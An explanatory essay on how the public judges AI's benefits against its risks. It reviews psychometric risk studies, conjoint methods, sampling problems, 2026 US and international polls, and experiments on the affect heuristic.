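# How the public weighs AI's benefits and harms, and what experience of the benefits changes

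## How judgements of AI's benefits and harms are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human judgement, such as reading a medical scan, pricing an insurance policy or writing a letter. Like other technologies, it brings both benefits and harms, which may fall on different people. Researchers have studied how the public weighs such trade-offs for more than fifty years, at first for nuclear power, pesticides and food additives, and now for AI. With AI, people can easily describe a fear of losing their job, but may struggle to name the benefits even if they have them every day. This raises the question of whether people can judge the trade-off fairly when they see the risk but not the benefit.

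Surveys measure perceived risk and perceived benefit, which are how much harm or gain a person thinks a technology brings, whatever the true amount. A high score for perceived risk is not evidence that the technology is dangerous or that the public is mistaken. Surveys can measure personal judgements, about what AI will do to the respondent, or societal judgements, about what it will do to the country or to humanity. The two can differ, as when a nurse expects AI to make her own shifts easier but to harm her country.

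### Benefits that people do not notice

People can miss a benefit because they don't recognise that it comes from AI. Few people credit AI for the filter that keeps junk out of their email, for example. They can also miss a benefit when AI prevents a harm. If a bank's software blocks a thief's payment, the cardholder may notice nothing. Other benefits are spread thinly or go to somebody else. When route-planning software saves a delivery firm a few pence on each parcel, customers see at most a slightly smaller price rise. Harms can be hard to notice for similar reasons, since an applicant whom a hiring program screens out may never learn why.

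Older technologies offer precedents. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared risks and benefits across common industries and activities. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from imposed hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. The first genetically modified (GM) crops benefited producers more clearly than consumers, as Rowe and Watermeyer note in a review for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Governments and industry answered the opposition with reassurance about risk. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) argue in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that this did not address the perceived lack of benefit. Among Europeans who took a side on both questions in a 1999 survey,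 62% thought GM food risky and saw no benefit in it. Mobile phones also raised health fears, but people bought them because they were useful. In CORDIS's *GMOs acceptance hinges on proven benefits*, the sociologist Brian Wynne observed that insulin from genetically engineered bacteria was controversial only briefly because people could see its benefit.

### Four explanations for wariness

A common explanation of public wariness about AI, as with genetically modified food, is that people judge the risks without having experienced the benefits. Three other explanations fit the same polls about equally well.

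People may see AI's benefits and still not trust the companies and governments in charge to control the harms. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mostly from the United States and Britain, found low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often no great trust in governments.

People may also recognise AI's benefits but object that gains and harms are shared unequally, with the benefits going to others. Slovic and colleagues report that the critics Otway and Thomas made a similar argument in 1982, holding that disputes supposedly about risk are really about whether institutions are legitimate and whether hazards and benefits are distributed fairly.

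Alternatively, the worry may be well founded. When researchers ask laypeople to estimate how many deaths a hazard causes in a year, their answers come fairly close to the technical estimates. Their ratings of "risk" depart from those estimates because they also consider the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations, which experts mostly leave out. Laypeople and experts therefore disagree about what to count as risk, and laypeople aren't necessarily wrong.

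Each explanation implies a different way to change people's minds. If inexperience is the cause, people who use AI and gain from it should come to accept more of its risk. If distrust is the cause, people should accept the same tool more readily from an operator they trust. If people object to unequal shares of the gains, redistribution should help and more information should not. And if the worry is well founded, experience of AI could deepen it. In practice, the causes are hard to separate. The Europeans who saw no benefit in GM food also had less trust in government, industry and shops than those who saw both benefit and risk. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that low trust may partly explain why they saw no benefit.

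### The psychometric approach

Starr had inferred what people accept from what they already put up with, assuming that society had reached a near-optimal balance by trial and error. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people directly instead. Their method became the psychometric approach, in which participants rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings.

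*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes a close replication of the procedure. Participants judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. One group rated only benefits, including jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and the other rated only the risk of dying. Each group was told to ignore what the other was rating. Participants put the 30 items in order, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as beneficial as the lowest got 20. Both groups then said how many times safer each item would have to be, or how many times riskier it could be, to be just acceptable. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives the acceptable level of risk. Motor vehicles scored 50 for risk and participants wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3. Finally, participants rated the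 character of each risk on nine scales, including whether people take it on voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and how much they dread it.

*How safe is safe enough?* (1978) surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon and reduced nine rating scales to two dimensions, called dread risk and unknown risk. Perceived risk and perceived benefit were only weakly related. Acceptable risk, however, rose with benefit (the correlations were 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups), which suggests that the public would accept more risk in return for more benefit. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the same task to 75 online workers. The rank order of the 30 items had hardly changed, but benefit and acceptable risk were no longer significantly correlated (−0.19 and −0.12). Slovic and colleagues, drawing on several early studies, still thought that people tolerate more risk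 from things they value highly. The original design offers only thin evidence for this, and that evidence concerns items more than individuals. No participant rated both risk and benefit, so the correlations compare average scores and cannot show whether any individual accepted more risk for more benefit.

This approach seems to predict that people will fear AI, which *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) places high in novelty and low in perceived control. The fullest application is a German survey by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), reported in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Its 1,100 participants each rated 15 out of 71 short statements about what AI might do within a decade. With zero as neutral, the average score was +34.7% for perceived risk and −5.2% for benefit, or slightly towards useless. Participants rated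 the statements they thought riskier as less useful, which some psychologists attribute to the affect heuristic, in which one overall feeling influences both ratings. The averages depend heavily on the choice of statements. These included AI "is misused by criminals" and "decides about our death" alongside AI making medical diagnoses, and a list with more uses like diagnosis and fewer like criminal misuse would have produced more favourable averages.

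### Ratings and "which outweighs" questions

Separate ratings keep the two sides of a trade apart, and that is their great merit. In the GM survey, 18% of those who took a side saw both risk and benefit, and about half of them wanted GM food encouraged. Another 6% saw neither, and only about a quarter of them did. Asked simply whether the benefits outweigh the risks, people in both groups might well have answered "about equal", for quite different reasons. (These shares leave out everyone who was neutral or did not know, which flatters the impression of a public with firm views.)

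Ratings of risk and benefit have no common unit. In a 1978 study, "risk" meant the risk of dying. *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of health chatbots, measured risk by agreement with ten statements, such as that it is a risk that a chatbot could leak private information. A person can agree with that statement and still think a leak is unlikely or unimportant. Scores from studies that measure risk so differently cannot be compared directly. Ratings also don't require people to make trade-offs, so a person can rate everything as both risky and useful.

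Many polls ask people directly whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the benefits of AI for legal consultation outweigh the risks. The average was 3.29, slightly above the midpoint. This kind of question makes respondents weigh the benefits and harms themselves, which is closer to what a voter or customer does, but it doesn't show how large they think each is. An answer of 3 may come from someone who sees large benefits and large harms, someone who sees little of either, or someone who has never thought about it.

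### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment measures how people weigh benefits against harms by having them choose between options whose features vary at random. In an invented example, a hospital is buying AI to read scans, and the tools differ only in how long patients wait for a result and how many tumours in every hundred the software misses. Respondents might choose between a tool that gives results in two days and misses four tumours in a hundred, and one that takes two weeks and misses two. They then see a new pair. After a few thousand choices, the researchers count how often each kind of tool was chosen.

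| Wait for result | Tumours missed per 100 | Share of times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 2 | 80% |
| Two days | 4 | 45% |
| Two weeks | 2 | 50% |
| Two weeks | 4 | 25% |

The fast tools won 62.5% of the time on average (the mean of 80 and 45) and the slow ones 37.5%, so speed raised a tool's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. Accuracy raised it by 30 points (65 minus 35). On average, these respondents would give up the faster result to halve the misses. Each of these differences is called an average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the average change in a package's chance of winning when one feature changes, with the other features held fixed and then averaged over.

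The same arithmetic works with many more than two features. In *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) showed 503 Americans 15 pairs each of imaginary presidential candidates described by ten features. Respondents saw only about 15,000 of the more than 200,000 possible candidates, but that was enough to estimate each feature's effect. A straight candidate, for example, did about 4 points better than a gay one. Because several features vary at once, respondents may also feel less exposed when they choose for reasons they would not admit to.

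These results are easy to misread. In the table, speed adds 30 points when the tool is accurate and only 20 when it is not, and the published figure is the average of the two. If the researchers had shown accurate tools more often, that figure could have been different even if people's preferences were the same. Bansak and colleagues also warn that a positive effect does not mean most people prefer the feature, because a minority who choose on speed alone can outweigh a majority who slightly prefer slower tools. Finally, the weights apply only to the values respondents were shown. If the choice had been between two missed tumours and twenty, accuracy would presumably have mattered far more than anything else.

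### Paid choices

All these methods record stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose. A paid choice involves a real exchange. For example, a researcher might offer participants £5 for a month of their location data and see who accepts. This is a stronger test because an insincere answer has real consequences. But people sometimes accept a bad bargain because they need the money or don't know what they are giving away. Starr's approach had a related weakness on a larger scale, because people can put up with a risk without approving of it. Slovic and colleagues found that people regard the current level of risk from most activities as too high. There are also trades that individuals cannot make, such as paying for slightly lower national unemployment, and stated preferences are often the only evidence available on societal questions of that kind.

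Stated preferences can resemble real decisions. Bansak and colleagues cite a comparison of conjoint experiments with Swiss votes on whether to grant citizenship to particular immigrants, in which some conjoint designs came close to the actual votes. They also acknowledge that such checks are rare.

### Who answers

Even a well-worded poll can mislead if its participants don't represent the population. In a probability sample, researchers draw participants at random, for example by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. An opt-in panel takes anyone who signs up, often for a small reward. In 2021, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind, with about 5,000 adults in each, and checked the answers against official statistics. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports that the opt-in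 samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for the probability panels. Among adults under 30, whose views on AI attract a lot of attention, the opt-in error was about 11 points.

Much of that error came from bogus respondents, who rush through surveys for the reward and tend to say yes to everything. They will agree in one question that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and in another that its risks outweigh its benefits. AI has made this fraud easier. In a May 2026 Pew Research Center *Q&A*, Pew's methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, estimated that someone running five AI-driven accounts on opt-in panels could in theory make $30,000 a month, compared with about $22 from cheating on Pew's own panel.

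The American Association for Public Opinion Research advises against calling volunteer panels "representative" and considers it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for them, as Langer (2026) reminded pollsters in *Opt-in Online Research*. Academic papers are less strict. Brauner and colleagues describe their German sample as representative because it matched the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but it came from an online participant pool, and people who join such pools may well be more comfortable with technology than other people. This matters less for experiments. If researchers randomly assign versions of a question, the comparison between versions is fair even in an unrepresentative sample, although the size of the effect may differ in the general population. Probability panels are also biased. All three in Pew's test overstated turnout in the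 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because voters are more likely to answer surveys.

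## What surveys in 2026 find about AI's benefits and risks

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, however pollsters ask. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five national surveys based on probability samples and found this result in every one.

The five surveys asked different questions. Pew asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does more harm or more good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University asked people by telephone whether AI will do more good or more harm in their own day-to-day lives (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what impact AI will have on the United States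 over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

| Survey | Date in 2026 and number of adults | Subject of the question | Favourable | Middle answer | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, for Pew | June, 3,488 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
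| Gallup | May, 3,270 | Harm or good that AI does | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July, 1,320 | Impact on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | March, 1,397 | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 34% | None offered | 55% |
| ABC News | October, 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 42% | None offered | 57% |

People who were unsure or skipped the question make up the rest.

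Americans were much more likely to give a favourable answer when pollsters didn't offer a middle one. Between 9% and 18% did so in polls with a middle answer, compared with 34% and 42% in polls without one. The unfavourable share varied less, so many people who choose the middle answer probably lean towards AI. If Gallup had dropped its middle answer and got the same result as ABC, 33 of the 52 percentage points in the middle would have gone to "more good" and 18 to "more harm". This estimate is rough, because the two polls asked different questions five months apart. A pollster could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning respondents to the two versions within one survey.

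The same sum would work for Pew only if nearly everyone in its middle group leaned favourable, which is hard to believe. A likelier reason for Pew's low favourable figure is its use of the words "excited" and "concerned". A patient can be concerned about an operation and still want it. When Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, 80% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

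Polls that ask directly about benefits and risks also give different results. In an NBC News poll of registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, 34% thought AI's benefits outweigh its costs and 57% thought the opposite. But Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports a near tie, with 35% agreeing that the benefits outweigh the risks and 37% disagreeing. Verasight let people answer "neither", and 27% did. It also asked whether they agreed with a favourable statement. People tend to agree with the statements pollsters give them, so this wording probably understates the opposition.

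*Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July HarrisX poll in which 56% of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably. An NBC poll a few months earlier found 26% favourable and 46% unfavourable. Neutral answers explain only part of the difference, because among voters who took a side, 61% were favourable in the HarrisX poll and 36% in NBC's. The two polls may have reached different kinds of people or asked them different questions before the one about AI.

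### Trends since 2021

In 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% said the reverse, a ratio of about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Because so few people are more excited than concerned, a small change in their share changes the ratio a lot. With the same share concerned, the ratio would be 6.5 if 8% were more excited and 5.2 if 10% were. The question has also changed a little. In 2021, as Roser notes, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which sound fairly harmless.

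Most of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, when concern rose from 38% to 52%. The total has barely changed since, but only because opposite changes in some age groups have offset each other. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

In Gallup's polling, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, partly because fewer people had no opinion. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the September poll, found a similar 53%.

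Individual opinions change more than these totals do. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, so a fair number must have changed their answer.

Young people's views of AI have worsened the most on Gallup's measure, and they have also become more worried about work. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. They have more to lose if they are right, because most of their careers are ahead of them. They are also the age group most familiar with AI tools, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their change of mind.

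### Separate ratings, and the reasons people give

In 2025 Pew Research Center asked Americans to rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 57% rated the risks high or very high, 25% rated the benefits that way, and 15% rated both that way. By subtraction, 42% rated only the risks high, 10% only the benefits, and 33% neither. A single question about whether the benefits outweigh the risks might not have distinguished the 15% who rated both high from the 33% who rated neither high.

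The separate ratings also suggest that failing to see AI's benefits is not the main reason people worry about it. Among people who saw large benefits, 60% also rated the risks high, compared with 56% of everyone else. The second figure would be higher, though no more than about 70%, without the people who were unsure about AI altogether. Only 18% of Americans rated AI's benefits low or very low, and the most common rating was "medium", at 41%.

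Pew then asked people to explain their ratings in their own words. Among those who rated the risks high, 27% wrote that AI would erode human abilities and connections. One woman in her thirties thought many people "seek the path of least resistance" and that overcoming hardship builds character. A schoolteacher feared that her pupils would not develop curiosity or learn to solve problems for themselves. Another 18% of this group mentioned false information, 17% doubted people could control AI, and 11% worried about criminals and other malicious users.

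Jobs are not among the leading reasons Pew describes. But in ABC's October poll, which asked about risks one by one, 65% said there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. A list can remind people of dangers they would not think to mention in answer to an open question.

Among people who rated the benefits high, 41% gave efficiency as the reason, often meaning time saved on dull tasks. Another 23% hoped AI would extend what people and technology can do, for example in science and medicine. A woman in her sixties wrote that AI could speed up diagnosis, especially in rural areas, where patients depend on one doctor's knowledge.

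About a third of those who rated the benefits low gave the erosion of human abilities as their reason, which is a harm. They may have subtracted the harms before rating the benefits, or their negative feelings about AI may have lowered the rating (the affect heuristic). Either way, a low benefit rating is weak evidence that someone has failed to notice what AI does for them.

Opinions also vary widely by subject. When Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. In the other twelve areas, more people expected harm than good. The gap was smallest for government services (24% positive, 31% negative) and largest for privacy and data security (6% and 69%). As with the German statements in the previous section, the overall impression depends on which subjects the survey asks about. This one included children's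 safety online but not, for example, translation or navigation.

Even when a poll has people rate benefits and risks separately, its wording can tilt the comparison. In the ABC poll, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, and 34% saw a "big chance" that AI would make everyday tasks easier. The two phrases can imply different odds. Someone could reasonably call a one-in-twenty chance of extinction a high risk, but few people would call a one-in-twenty chance of easier tasks a big chance.

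### What AI will do to me, and to everyone else

People usually rate AI's effects on themselves more favorably than its effects on society. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, 16% expected a positive impact on society over 20 years and 40% a negative one. For themselves, 23% expected a positive impact and 31% a negative one. In the ABC poll, 42% called AI good for society and 50% called it good for them personally. In a November 2025 Fox News poll, 37% of voters thought AI was good for society and half thought it was a good thing in day-to-day life.

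This gives some support to the idea that experience makes people judge AI less harshly, since they know their own lives at first hand but learn about the rest of the country largely from the news. But respondents to both the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys still expected AI to do them more harm than good.

The gap is widest for jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. These beliefs are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers would still keep theirs.

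*Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), a paper for the Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, uses data from about 5,100 workers whom Pew surveyed in December 2022. Of these, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, while 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford accepts that this gap alone does not prove bias, because nobody knows each worker's true risk, so he looked at whether the gap changes with experience of AI. He compared workers who interacted with AI several times a day or more with all the others, weighting the two groups to match on characteristics such as age, income and industry.

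| Expected a major impact on workers in general? | Less frequent users expecting one on themselves | Frequent users expecting one on themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 49% | 59% |
| No | 9% | 9% |

Ford concludes that inexperience keeps most workers from applying the general forecast to themselves, and that the gap will close as they use AI more. If he is right, experience makes people feel more exposed. But the evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. Ford treats expecting a "major impact" as concern, though the impact could be a welcome one. Frequent users may also just hold jobs that AI is more likely to change, which Ford acknowledges he cannot rule out. The survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so few of these frequent users can have had much practice with a chatbot. Many may just have been quicker to notice AI in ordinary software.

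More recent figures are inconclusive. In Quinnipiac's polls, general pessimism about jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while workers' concern about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. The gap between the two widened from 35 to 40 percentage points, but personal concern grew faster relative to its starting level.

### Australia and the rest of the world

Australians have also become warier of AI. For *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), the Lowy Institute asked people whether AI's potential benefits outweigh its potential risks to society or the reverse, with no middle option. The share saying the benefits outweigh the risks fell from 45% in 2024 to 34% in 2026, while the share saying the opposite rose from 52% to 64%. The 2026 result is close to NBC's for American voters.

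Worldwide, opinion seems to have moved the other way. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that 59% of people across the countries surveyed in 2025 thought AI products and services offered more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024. The share who said such products made them nervous also rose, to 52%.

Some of the contrast probably comes from how the questions were asked. "Products and services" may bring to mind a translation app or a phone camera, whereas "risks to society" may bring to mind unemployment and faked videos. The worldwide survey also asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements, a format that tends to produce agreement. The dates differ too. The worldwide figures rose until 2025, and Gallup's American figures were also improving until then. American opinion worsened sharply in 2026, so worldwide figures for that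 year may also be less positive.

Optimism also varies by country, from very high in Indonesia and China to low in Japan. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria and three Middle Eastern countries use AI at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58% worldwide. This fits the idea that experiencing the benefits makes people more positive about AI, but trust could explain the pattern equally well. In Indonesia 76% of people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. India fits the experience explanation poorly, because workers there use AI heavily but nervousness rose by 14 points in a year, more than anywhere else, while excitement rose by 2.

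### A "crisis of trust", or products few people asked for

In an August 2026 statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, denied that he and other AI leaders had caused the public's negative view of AI by warning about the risks. Amodei called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding new ways to cheat them. He did not think advertising would help. He said that most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" would work.

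Trust is low. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Ipsos (2026) asked which political party people trusted to handle each of 13 issues, and 49% trusted neither on AI, the highest figure for any issue. Distrust is a less convincing explanation of the trend. In Gallup's polls, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly is somewhat higher than in 2023, but the share of people who think AI does more harm than good is about the same. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026 as the "more harm" share rose from 36% to 47%, but a low opinion of AI may have caused the distrust rather than the reverse.

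Amodei's remark about cancer fits the polls less well. Most Americans already expect AI to help medical research, as Annenberg found, but only 18% expect its overall impact on the country to be positive. They seem to believe in the medical benefit but not think it is enough to make AI good for the country overall. An actual cure might change their views more than the expectation of one, but surveys can't test that before a cure exists.

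Explaining people's views of AI by distrust also leaves out who stands to gain from it. In a Quinnipiac University (2025) survey, 60% of people in households earning more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do more good than harm in day-to-day life, compared with 38% of all adults. Richer people may expect a larger share of the gains, though they may also have used AI more.

Other critics blame the products. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, lists the worsening quality of online services among the causes, alongside fear, hostility to data centres and dislike of powerful technology executives. The journalist Nilay Patel, in an essay that Willison recommended in April, argues that people in the software business see everything as something to automate and that most other people do not. He points out that large companies have spent more than a decade failing to interest the public in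 automated homes. Pew's February survey supports this point, since only 13% of Americans with a thermostat said that theirs used AI. About half of adults did not use chatbots, and 60% of them gave lack of interest as a major reason, compared with 54% for privacy and 45% for doubts about accuracy. Among chatbot users, 61% said that chatbots helped their productivity, but only 16% said that chatbots made them happier.

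## How people combine benefit and risk into one judgement

People could form an opinion of a technology by judging its benefits and risks separately and then weighing them against each other. Or they could use the affect heuristic and infer both from an overall good or bad feeling about the technology. If people judge AI this way, failing to notice a benefit could make them see less benefit in AI and, because they would like it less, more risk too.

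Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed the heuristic to explain a puzzle in the psychometric surveys. Risk and benefit probably rise together in the real world, since a dangerous product with little use is unlikely to stay legal, but people usually rate more beneficial things as less risky. They tend to see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes and food additives as risky and not very beneficial. An earlier study by Alhakami and Slovic had linked this pattern to how much people liked each item. But people might also have been calculating. When asked how risky X-rays are, for example, they might have subtracted the benefit and reported what was left. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether feeling played a part.

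### Time pressure and one-sided information

For the first experiment, the researchers reasoned that people in a hurry rely more on feeling because they have less time to analyse. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 items, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power plants, for risk and for benefit to Australian society. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown and a beep when time ran out. The rest had no time limit.

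The researchers then calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings for each item. It averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure, meaning that students who thought alcohol riskier generally thought it less beneficial. Without time pressure it was 0.07, so the two ratings were almost unrelated.

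The groups were small, and the difference was statistically significant for only five items. The time pressure was also mild. The hurried students took about 4.4 seconds over each risk rating and the others about 5.5, so neither group deliberated for long. A person in a hurry might also use a simple rule, such as "risky things are bad", without feeling much.

The second experiment tested the heuristic more directly. In it, 213 University of Oregon students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Each text described only the risks or only the benefits, and presented them as either high or low, depending on the student's group. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described a good safety record and federal regulators at every plant.

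After reading that, the students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61, but they also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Someone reasoning strictly would have changed only the risk rating. Across the three technologies and four kinds of text, the average rating for whichever of risk or benefit the text did not mention moved in the predicted direction in 10 of 12 cases. For individual students, the texts shifted the rating they were aimed at only about half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

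### A replication with one exception

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. They used the same three technologies and the same texts.

| What the text told people | Average change in the rating it did not mention |
|---|---|
| Risks are high | Perceived benefit fell by 1.01 |
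| Risks are low | Perceived benefit rose by 0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Perceived risk fell by 0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Perceived risk fell by 0.14 |

The last row is the exception. People who read the low-benefit texts rated the benefits considerably lower afterwards, but they did not see more risk, as they should have if they had been judging risk from an overall feeling. There were signs of this in the original experiment, where both failed predictions came from low-benefit texts.

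Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not stir people's feelings the way news of a danger does. Alternatively, people may know that useless products are rarely very dangerous, because a product that was both would not survive on the market. Something other than feeling may also connect the ratings. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither the original experiment nor the replication tested whether feelings produced the effect, and some of the texts gave readers grounds for ordinary inference. Readers of the high-benefit text on nuclear power learned that it already supplies a substantial share of American electricity, and could reasonably conclude that something so widely used must be fairly safe.

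These results support only part of the claim that unseen benefits make AI look riskier. Telling people about a benefit lowered the risk they perceived, though by less than one point on a 10-point scale. By analogy, a cardholder who learns that AI has been blocking thieves' payments might then see AI as somewhat safer. But people who learned that a benefit was small did not perceive more risk, so a low opinion of the benefits doesn't seem to raise perceived risk.

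Reading about risks changed perceived benefit more than reading about benefits changed perceived risk. Reading about dangers lowered perceived benefit by a full point, which suggests that many people who rate AI as both risky and useless may have judged the risk first. That would fit the answers of some Americans who told Pew they rated AI's benefits low because it erodes human abilities. However, none of these experiments was about AI. They also measured people's reactions immediately after reading a paragraph, and years of using a product could have a larger or different effect.

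### How Germans valued 71 AI scenarios

In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, 1,100 participants rated the risk and benefit of each AI scenario. They also rated whether the scenario would be positive or negative overall, which the researchers call its value. The average value was −19.7 on a scale from −100 to +100.

Participants valued some scenarios positively even though they thought them risky. Of the 16 scenarios with a positive average value, 14 scored above neutral for risk. The value participants gave a scenario hardly depended on how likely they thought it was.

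Brauner and colleagues used a regression, a method that finds the weights that best predict one rating from others. Each extra point of benefit went with 0.710 more points of value, and each extra point of risk with 0.504 fewer. With a constant of about 1.5 points, which makes the averages match, the formula is:

value = 1.5 + (0.710 × benefit) − (0.504 × risk)

The table applies it to six of the scenarios.

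| Within ten years, AI … | Risk | Benefit | Value from the formula | Value participants gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 5.2 | 31.1 | 21 | 23.8 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 | 14 | 16.0 |
| independently drives automobiles | 36.1 | 22.3 | −1 | 3.6 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 45.8 | 4.1 | −19 | −21.9 |
| creates valuable works of art | −11.2 | −37.6 | −20 | −16.0 |
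| is misused by criminals | 68.4 | −27.0 | −52 | −66.1 |

People judged AI art and AI surveillance similarly poorly overall. They thought the art was harmless but useless, and the surveillance was slightly useful but dangerous.

Raising benefit and risk equally would raise a scenario's value, because benefit has the larger weight. The published correlations imply weights of about +0.67 for benefit and −0.45 for risk, measured in standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a scenario from the average). A scenario one standard deviation above average on both would therefore have a value about 0.2 standard deviations above average (0.67 − 0.45). The result is similar on the rating scale, where 10 extra points of each would add 7.1 points of value and take away 5.0. On average, then, about 7 points of benefit make up for 10 points of risk.

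From this, Brauner and colleagues conclude that improving and demonstrating AI's benefits is the key to more positive attitudes, though they add that high risk can undo the gain. If the weights were the only evidence, the averages would make me less sure that benefits are the key, because risk has a smaller weight than benefit but a much higher average rating.

Risk lowers the average value by about 17.5 points (0.504 × the average risk rating of 34.7), while benefit lowers it by only 3.7. Raising the average value to zero through benefits alone would take about 28 more points of perceived benefit. People would then have to see the average scenario, across a set that includes some involving criminals, as being as useful as a self-driving car.

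### What the weights leave open

Risk and benefit together explain 96.4% of the variance in value, so the formula reproduces nearly all the differences between the scenarios' averages. This doesn't mean it could predict an individual's opinion that well, because about 230 people rated each scenario and averaging cancels most of their disagreements. If one person loves the idea of self-driving cars and another hates it, for reasons unrelated to risk or usefulness, their opinions mostly cancel out in the average.

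The survey also used a single question for each rating, and half of the participants finished the whole questionnaire, with five ratings for each of 15 scenarios, in under ten minutes. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick reactions rather than careful assessments. One sign of this is that they asked separately about risk to the participant and risk to society, and the averages were so similar (a correlation of 0.93) that they dropped the second question. Other surveys find that people distinguish clearly between what AI will do to them and what it will do to everyone else.

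Value and benefit are also close in meaning. The benefit scale ran from "useless" to "useful" and the value scale from "negative" to "positive", and the scenarios' average ratings on the two scales had a correlation of 0.90. If the two scales partly measure the same thing, benefit will get a large weight regardless of how people combine benefit and risk.

The most serious difficulty is that the direction of cause is unclear. The regression assumes that people judge overall value from risk and benefit. Under the affect heuristic, they start with a judgement of overall value and derive their risk and benefit ratings from it. Either process would produce these correlations, so a survey that collects all three ratings together cannot show which one occurred.

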